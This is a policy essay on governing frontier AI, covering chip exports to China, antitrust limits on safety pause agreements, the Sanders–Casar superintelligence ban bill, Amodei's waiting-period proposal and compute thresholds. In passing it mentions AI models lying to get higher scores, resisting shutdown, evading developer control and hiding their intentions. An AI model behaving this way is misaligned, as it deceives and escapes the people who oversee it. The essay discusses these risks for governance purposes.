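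Unconditional subsidies for data centres also speed up both races, because new capacity lets companies serve more customers at lower prices but can also be used to train larger models. In return for the money, a government could require the owners to report large training runs, admit inspectors and reserve some capacity for safety research. The richest companies can build without subsidies, so conditions on permits or electricity connections might constrain them more than conditions on grants.

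### Selling Nvidia chips to a Chinese cloud company

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chip, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 sales to China. Tencent runs a large cloud business, so its order is a good test of which policy would serve each aim.

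**Market share.** If each chip cost $30,000, the order would bring in $4.5 billion, compared with the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from selling less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October. The sale would also keep Tencent's engineers writing software for Nvidia's chips and deny the order to Huawei, its main Chinese rival. These are good reasons to sell, but mostly for Nvidia. American cloud companies compete with Tencent for customers abroad and want the same scarce chips, so even policymakers with purely commercial aims would have to choose whose market share to protect. In 2025 a bill called the GAIN AI Act would have given US companies first claim on the chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort to keep it out of that year's defence bill.

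**Military lead.** For this goal, the gap between the two countries matters more than the revenue. Tencent and Alibaba are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and a model trained on these chips could help find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. Selling only an older generation preserves part of the lead, but a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. By this test, the sale is therefore a bad idea unless Huawei could soon supply equally good chips. If it could, refusing the sale would cost Nvidia the revenue, give Huawei a protected home market and barely delay China.

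**Superintelligence risk.** In the two-team model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions, which is one reason to refuse the sale. With an enmity of 0.5, halving the American lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that Tencent would use the chips to race. AI governance researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI and mainly wanted to spread AI through its economy. If they are still right, many of the chips would run chatbots and shopping sites, and the sale would be less dangerous. But Tencent could later use the same chips for something else.

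The military and superintelligence tests therefore both point towards refusal, but they differ on what should happen to the 150,000 chips instead. If Nvidia sells them to an American laboratory, America's military lead grows both because China has fewer chips and because America has more. Superintelligence risk might still rise, because the American laboratories are also racing one another, and a wider lead over China makes the leader safer only if the leader uses it to slow down.

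Concerns about loss of control and military power can also lead to different views on a monitored sale. Someone worried mainly about loss of control might prefer American chips that report their location in a Tencent data centre to Huawei chips that nobody outside China can count, while someone worried mainly about military power would care about what the chips can do, regardless of where they are.

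Washington has begun to draw finer distinctions, with an export rule that makes a rough attempt to restrain the race to superintelligence while leaving part of the commercial race alone. Chinese companies that couldn't buy restricted chips had been renting them in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to computing power above a threshold (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tencent's approved purchase is 200 times as large. The rule aims to limit China's ability to train its best models, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration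 Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

Congress may go further. In early December its leaders cleared three measures for the annual defence bill, which neither chamber had yet passed in its final form. Eastland describes them as follows:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies.
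- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Dutch company ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

The Overwatch ban would last 18 months, although Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that would have made it permanent. Eighteen months is short in a contest for customers or military power that lasts decades, but it covers most of the period that counts for someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive within two years. According to Eastland, the ban would also not cover the H200, so Tencent's order would still depend on a licensing decision. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, would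 give Congress 30 days to block such a licence.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to serving every aim, because monitoring chips would help enforce export controls now and could help verify an international limit on training later. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in late November or early December, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud customers to install its own software for locating chips.

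### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

If the four largest carmakers agreed to launch no new models for a year, each could keep selling its old cars without fear that a rival would bring out a better one, and buyers would be worse off. Competition law exists to stop such deals. An agreement between AI companies to slow down has the same form, whatever its purpose.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against their harms. But some kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could well treat a coordinated pause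 as illegal per se.

The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but its rivals may carry on. If the companies sign a contract to stop together, the risk is high. As a compromise, each could contract separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a joint contract, although one company's failed test would still halt its rivals' work. Companies need notification, verification and penalties to trust that the others have stopped, and a prosecutor could use each of these to prove they had an agreement.

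It is also unclear whether a court would accept safety as a defence. In the 1970s an association of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, since the potential harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further and believes that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. That is plausible if the pause does prevent one, but a judge would have to estimate the probability of a disaster, on which experts disagree enormously.

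The problem has already arisen. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for laboratories in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits, and acknowledged that some of this might need antitrust waivers. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of conspiring to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's reply as evidence of intent.

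The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They object to private companies deciding this among themselves, and claim that the agreement makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable. Their case judges a measure meant for the superintelligence race by the standard of the commercial race, under which any successful slowdown harms consumers.

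Antitrust officials have mostly resisted calls for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from new rivals. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited laboratories to bring him their concerns (both quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's informal poll, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), also opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help.

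Officials have a precedent for such guidance. In 2014 the two agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar statement could cover a laboratory that warns its rivals about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards. It would be useful even if such warnings are already legal because, according to an article in Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact counterparts at other laboratories about security problems. But the 2014 statement doesn't cover agreements about how fast to develop AI, and guidance can't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

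Congress could offer firmer protection by amending two laws, as Felstead (2026) proposes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act has courts judge qualifying joint research under the more lenient rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for temporary pauses that demonstrably reduce risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats. Congress could extend that exemption to information about dangerous AI capabilities, though this would not protect an agreement to pause.

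Felstead considers a legal mandate the cleanest solution. If a statute required every developer to stop at a given level of capability, the companies would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with one another. This is a strong argument for separate government rules. Any plan that relies on laboratories to set common standards themselves is weaker because it needs such an agreement.

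EU law is somewhat more flexible. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph exempts those that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021), in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, analysed cooperation on AI under both the prohibition and the exemption. According to Huijts, carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they don't keep new companies out or stop them from growing. A pause that bound every leading laboratory would have difficulty meeting the exemption's last condition unless the laboratories kept competing over existing products.

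The European Commission fined several carmakers about $1 billion for a related kind of agreement. They had collaborated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to go beyond what the law required. Rivals who agree on a minimum standard of safety are therefore in a better legal position than rivals who agree on a maximum standard of performance, but a pacing agreement usually contains both.

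European officials have shown little enthusiasm for an agreement to slow AI development. Virkkunen called such an agreement unrealistic, because somebody would always want to accelerate, and said she would rather seek international safety rules. The EU's top antitrust enforcer argued that competition reduces the risks of AI (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Competition can give customers a safer alternative, but only when they can tell which product is safer.

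### One word for both races

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan supports exports of American AI, open-weight models and faster permits for data centres, which all help companies win customers. It also supports stricter enforcement of chip controls and government testing of frontier models for threats to national security. Scott objects that the plan treats innovation as a contest that one side must lose. A more practical problem is that "winning" covers both races, so officials can't use it to decide which race matters more. Within a year, the same administration both approved 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, which helps America win customers, and restricted how many chips Chinese companies can rent, which helps it stay ahead in training.

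Defenders of this approach have a serious reason to keep the goals together, since commercial strength pays for security. Sales fund the research, chips and engineers that keep a country ahead, and a country with the leading companies learns about dangerous capabilities first. The Hindustan Times columnist, who supports American leadership but doesn't discuss the plan itself, gives Mythos as an example. Because an American company built it first, the columnist argues, others had time to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. A country that abandoned commercial AI would also soon lack the experts it needed to inspect anyone else's.

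This is a good argument for having a strong AI industry, but it doesn't show that every sale makes a country safer. Nvidia would keep the profit from selling to Tencent, and nothing obliges it to spend that money on security. The argument also assumes that being ahead is safe. If Tegmark is right that the race to AGI is a suicide race, extra revenue only helps somebody finish it sooner. An official with a licence application from Tencent still has to decide which race matters more, and the plan's single goal supports either answer.

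## What separate rules have been adopted or proposed?

None of the main AI laws passed so far treats superintelligence as a separate category. They put extra duties on the most capable models or the largest developers, and those duties are the same whether a company is building a better sales assistant or trying to automate its own research. Proposals that single out superintelligence are still bills, essays and recommendations, ranging from a permanent ban to a government programme to build something close to superintelligence first.

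### Laws and promises already made

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs in this category once its training has used a certain amount of computing power. The duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. The developer must evaluate the model, test whether it can be made to misbehave, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model from the market.

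The Act has no special rule for superintelligence, but it reflects some of the concerns behind such a rule. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible systemic risks, and the code of practice that helps companies comply also lists loss of control as a risk. But the Act mostly excludes internal research models, as Huijts pointed out, so the Commission has little power while a developer is privately using a dangerous model to build the next one.

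California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using a model internally, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The risks it covers include a model evading its developer's control. But the law doesn't let California stop a company from developing a model. A company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size.

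New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large frontier developers from 1 January 2027. Illinois has gone a little further by requiring frontier developers to undergo safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Anthropic supported all three state laws. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes them as transparency laws, meant to let the public and researchers see risks as they emerge, and argues that binding rules are now needed.

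Disclosure also depends on the company's honesty. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy SB 53 alongside its existing policy. He takes this as proof that a laboratory will file one document for the law and keep another "for real". He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

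The US government has relied on promises. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
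- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- hire an independent outside auditor to check them too;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the whole arrangement.

The Accord is voluntary and leaves legislation for later. It doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring thinks these meetings may raise antitrust concerns of the kind already before a court in the September lawsuit.

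Despite its name, the Accord has no rule that applies only to superintelligence. On the day he signed it, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The new term also covers a chatbot for finding government services, which a second order promised Americans that day. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Using one term for both a benefits chatbot and a system that nobody can control will make it harder for officials to write separate rules for such a system, though the order on terminology gave them 60 days to propose a legal definition.

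### Who could stop a laboratory, and when

The proposals differ mainly in who would have the power to stop a laboratory and how early they could use it.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers it | What it forbids | What ordinary AI business may still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | Superintelligence, certain warning signs and, at first, all "advanced" development | Superintelligence for good; advanced development until rules exist | Sell less advanced AI now, and advanced AI later with approval |
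| Amodei's five principles | The government or testers it licenses | Training or internal use of a frontier model | Using a much stronger model on its successor for 60–90 days; going ahead when safeguards lag | Sell any model that passes its tests |
| OpenAI's two principles | Developers jointly, with "society" setting the final limit | A series of capability thresholds | Passing a threshold without adequate safeguards, or going too far beyond people | Compete as before between thresholds |
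| "Manhattan Project" for AGI | Congress and the president | Nothing, since it is a spending programme | Nothing | Continue, and bid for government contracts |
| International laboratory | Member states | Development above an agreed limit | Building the most advanced AI anywhere else | Sell AI below the limit |

### A ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until most scientists agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement proposes no agency, penalty or test, which probably made it easier for people who agree on little else to sign. Scientific consensus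 may be very hard to reach, since the most direct evidence about whether people can control a superintelligence would come from building one. Experiments on weaker systems could provide some evidence, but scientists would have to agree on how much of it applied to a superintelligence.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since written a ban into a bill, which they probably introduced on 23 September 2026, although it still had no number at that point. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives the date as 3 September, but the sponsors only announced the bill then. Roll Call reported on 23 September that they had unveiled the legislation that day. Sanders's press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes the bill as "today introduced", and ExecutiveGov's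 *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* dates his statement to a Wednesday, which 23 September was. Between the two dates, the sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence from AI that matches or exceeds people to AI that exceeds them.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also immediately pause the development of advanced AI. During the pause, the government would set up a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, to write safety rules. After that, a company would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. According to a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout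 their life cycle and supervise both the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare with the existing one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which would force it to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business.

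Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the permanent ban would cost AI companies no current sales. The pause could cost them a great deal, depending on how quickly a new department can write rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator of loans and credit cards, in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If the new department took as long, the pause would last two and a half years in an industry that releases new models every few months. Supporters of the bill would reply that a pause is meant to interrupt development.

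The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he praises the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. But if Christiano is right that current training methods already produce models that lie to get higher scores, a strict reading of "deceive" would cover products that people use at work today. A lenient reading would exempt those products but make the ban less useful as an early warning. The new department might have to choose between these readings, and the choice would determine how separate the bill's rules were from the regulation of ordinary AI.

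The bill has support from some employees of the companies it would restrain. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* cites Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or terribly and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present path. Both spoke as individuals, so their support is evidence of serious worry inside the laboratories but doesn't show how common that worry is.

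Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of US policy, but it would require American companies to stop before any other country had agreed to one.

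The campaign group Irreplaceable goes further than the statement and wants to halt all frontier development. It modelled its campaign on the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says the halt would give a slow Congress time to write good laws.

### A speed limit

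Amodei rejects a ban but has moved from supporting rules on the sale of frontier models towards supporting rules on how companies build them. His June essay compared these models to aircraft. He proposed that independent testers examine each one for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government have the power to block its deployment. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's accompanying framework applied only to developers that used very large amounts of computing power and had high AI revenue or research spending. Amodei added that more aggressive measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

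On 30 November 2026 he proposed some. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers would test and audit models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
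3. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access like that of employees, as bank supervisors do inside large banks.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is the most distinctive part. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself that exempts safety work. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company and thinks models may soon be capable of it. He compares the wait to a control rod slowing the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

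This rule separates the two races more neatly than a ban does, because it restricts one use of a model but leaves the model on the market. In principle, a laboratory could sell its new model to hospitals and banks during the 60 days if the model passed its safety tests, but couldn't use it to design the successor. A statute would still have to address customers' use of the model. Otherwise, a rival laboratory could buy access on the day of release and use the model for its own research, and the wait would slow only the company that made it.

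How much time would the wait gain? Research doesn't stop during those 60 days, because the laboratory can still use its previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research *a* times as fast as people working alone, and the new one would make it *b* times as fast. A wait of *T* days then delays progress by

*T*(1 − *a*/*b*) days.

If the old model triples the speed of research, a 60-day wait sets research back only 15 days when the new model would quadruple it, but 42 days when the new model would make research ten times as fast. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model is a big jump over the old one, which is when people most need time to study it.

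In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal with a much more detailed model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing could gain "an extra year or two", but even a 90-day wait would gain only about six months if the delay kept growing in proportion.

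These results depend on one forecasting model, and Gould and Bostock tested only the wait, not the whole plan. The fifth principle could cause a much longer delay, because a laboratory that failed to improve its safeguards would have to stop until it did. But that would require strict thresholds, which Amodei's principles leave to legislators. Apart from any effect on when superintelligence arrives, the wait would give people two or three months to discover whether a model cheats or hides its intentions before it had any influence over its successor.

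Supporters of a ban find the plan too weak. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote in response, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI objects that the industry could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and that nothing in the plan would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. Yoon's objection seems too strong given the fifth principle, but it fairly describes what a company could do if legislators adopted only the waiting period.

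Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a more fundamental objection. They think regulating models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor officials know how to reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Companies would then continue as before "with a stamp of approval". If Westover and Sheffield are right, risk assessments, audits and safety thresholds would all be unreliable. The waiting period would be less affected, because an official enforcing it would only need to judge whether a model was much more capable than the last one, not whether it was dangerous.

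Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants the law its chief executive describes. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI agrees with many of the proposals, but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei takes nearly the opposite position in his essay. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they obey the rules. He has promised to make the legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

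Some people in the industry think the plan goes too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects rules that only rich laboratories can afford to protect those laboratories from competition. He has a point about officials, although Amodei proposed in his June essay to limit the power to block models to the four dangers and asked for safeguards against political favouritism. The complaint about competition is weaker for a company like Argil, since the rules wouldn't apply to it unless it approached the frontier. It matters more for a company trying to catch up, which would face all the rules as soon as it became a serious rival.

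### A standard that developers share

The two principles in OpenAI's essay of the same day overlap with Amodei's plan. The second, which would require a developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, is close to his fifth. They differ mainly in who would be in charge. Amodei wants a law that lets government agencies or licensed testers refuse permission. OpenAI wants developers to agree on common standards, but doesn't propose anyone to enforce them.

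OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor its models, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. Critics of the industry describe the same trend. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. OpenAI's first test is therefore a sensible one. The company has also published its own perplexity scores over time so that others can start comparing.

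The other principle, a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, has no counterpart among Amodei's five. It would apply even to a system that seemed perfectly aligned. OpenAI gives no figure for the limit and leaves that to "society" to decide. The limit could also rise as safety techniques improve and as "human capabilities grow". Whether it is a real restraint depends on whether those capabilities include what people can do only with AI, such as work that no chemist could do without an AI assistant. If they do, every new model would make people more capable and so raise the limit for the next one.

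OpenAI says it wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose ground to careless ones. A voluntary standard would do little to prevent that, because a company that refused to join could keep racing while the others stopped to prove their safeguards. A binding agreement between the laboratories would fix this but would run into the antitrust problem that Felstead describes. A statute would solve both problems, and would make OpenAI's proposal much more like Amodei's. The proposal is still useful as a basis for a law, but as it stands it wouldn't require any developer to change its plans.

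### A separate developer

The remaining proposals would change who builds the most advanced AI. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*. The commission used "AGI" to mean systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

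The commission recommended long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, not the secret government laboratory that the plan's name suggests. The government would choose the goal and pay for it, while companies that also sell AI to the public would do much of the work. The plan would not prohibit those companies from doing anything. In practice, it is therefore the proposal least separate from commercial competition, even though it treats the race to AGI as a matter of national survival.

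Tegmark attacked the recommendation at the time. He argued that a system better than people at general thinking would also be better at AI research and could therefore improve itself at a terrifying rate, while a race would leave no time to learn how to control it. His objection applies to any national project that puts speed first. The commission's emphasis on racing gives little reason to expect that government scientists would be more careful than a company with shareholders, though a government that believed it could control the result might argue that they would be. Congress has not created such a programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in his order, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

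In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would forbid everyone else to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Companies could still develop weaker systems, and the members would share the benefits of what the consortium built.

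An international agency like the one OpenAI proposed in the same year would let companies build superintelligence and would inspect their work. It would be easier to set up than a consortium, because governments wouldn't have to take over any laboratories, but the companies would still compete with one another. A consortium would end that competition but would put a potentially decisive strategic advantage in one place. Its members would need to trust whoever ran it, and the danger of a small group seizing control from inside would be at least as great as in a private company. Neither institution exists, and both would need far more cooperation between governments than a national law would.

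### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January. In September, when Republicans held both chambers, the Los Angeles Times described the Sanders bill as facing long odds. The change of majority helps its sponsors only a little. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to advance in the Senate. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Trump can also veto whatever passes. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

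Rules closer to Amodei's have a better chance of being adopted. In early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain, but listed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules among the leading proposals. Some lawmakers also want companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress was already considering in October, would cover risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. None of these measures is a ban, and most would apply to frontier AI generally.

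The politics could still shift, since 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast, and some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow it down. Purser sees "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress. But lawmakers haven't agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the legislative framework that the White House published in March. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, keep electricity prices from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Almost all of these goals concern ordinary commercial AI, so the bill that Trump would most readily sign might contain no separate rules for superintelligence.

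## Can a law say where superintelligence begins?

A rule that applies only to superintelligence, or only to systems approaching it, needs a boundary. A company has to know which side a planned model would fall on, and an inspector or a court has to be able to check. Lawmakers and companies have used or proposed at least six boundaries: the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, tests for dangerous abilities, comparison with human performance, the share of AI research that AI does, and perplexity, the measure OpenAI prefers. The easiest to measure have little to do with superintelligence, and the more relevant ones are much harder to measure.

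### Computing power and revenue

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. California's SB 53 sets its line ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and also counts later fine-tuning. A common estimate for language models is six operations for each parameter and each token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each one. That makes

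6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a third of the EU's line.

The great advantage of this boundary is that a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities can be tested, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran.

But computing power is a poor guide to ability. By most estimates GPT-4 exceeded the EU's line in 2023, and nobody would call it superintelligent. DeepSeek V3 fell well below the line, yet DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as the leading American models of the time. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. If the amount needed fell to a third every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both lines. A METR employee who posts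 as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks such efficiency gains explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Neither line counts the computing power a model uses to answer questions, although models often do better when they work on a problem for longer.

Revenue is even simpler to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. California's $500 million test spares universities and start-ups a lot of paperwork. But revenue measures commercial success. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A revenue test would miss such a company for as long as it kept to that plan. It would also miss a government laboratory, which has no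 customers.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

OpenAI already tests its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and compares the results with two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI rates its newest frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two areas, according to the ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement.

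Such tests have the advantage of measuring something a law might want to prevent. A model that can help design a virus is dangerous whether or not it is superintelligent. But a developer can run the tests only after building at least part of the model, and they cover only dangers somebody has thought of.

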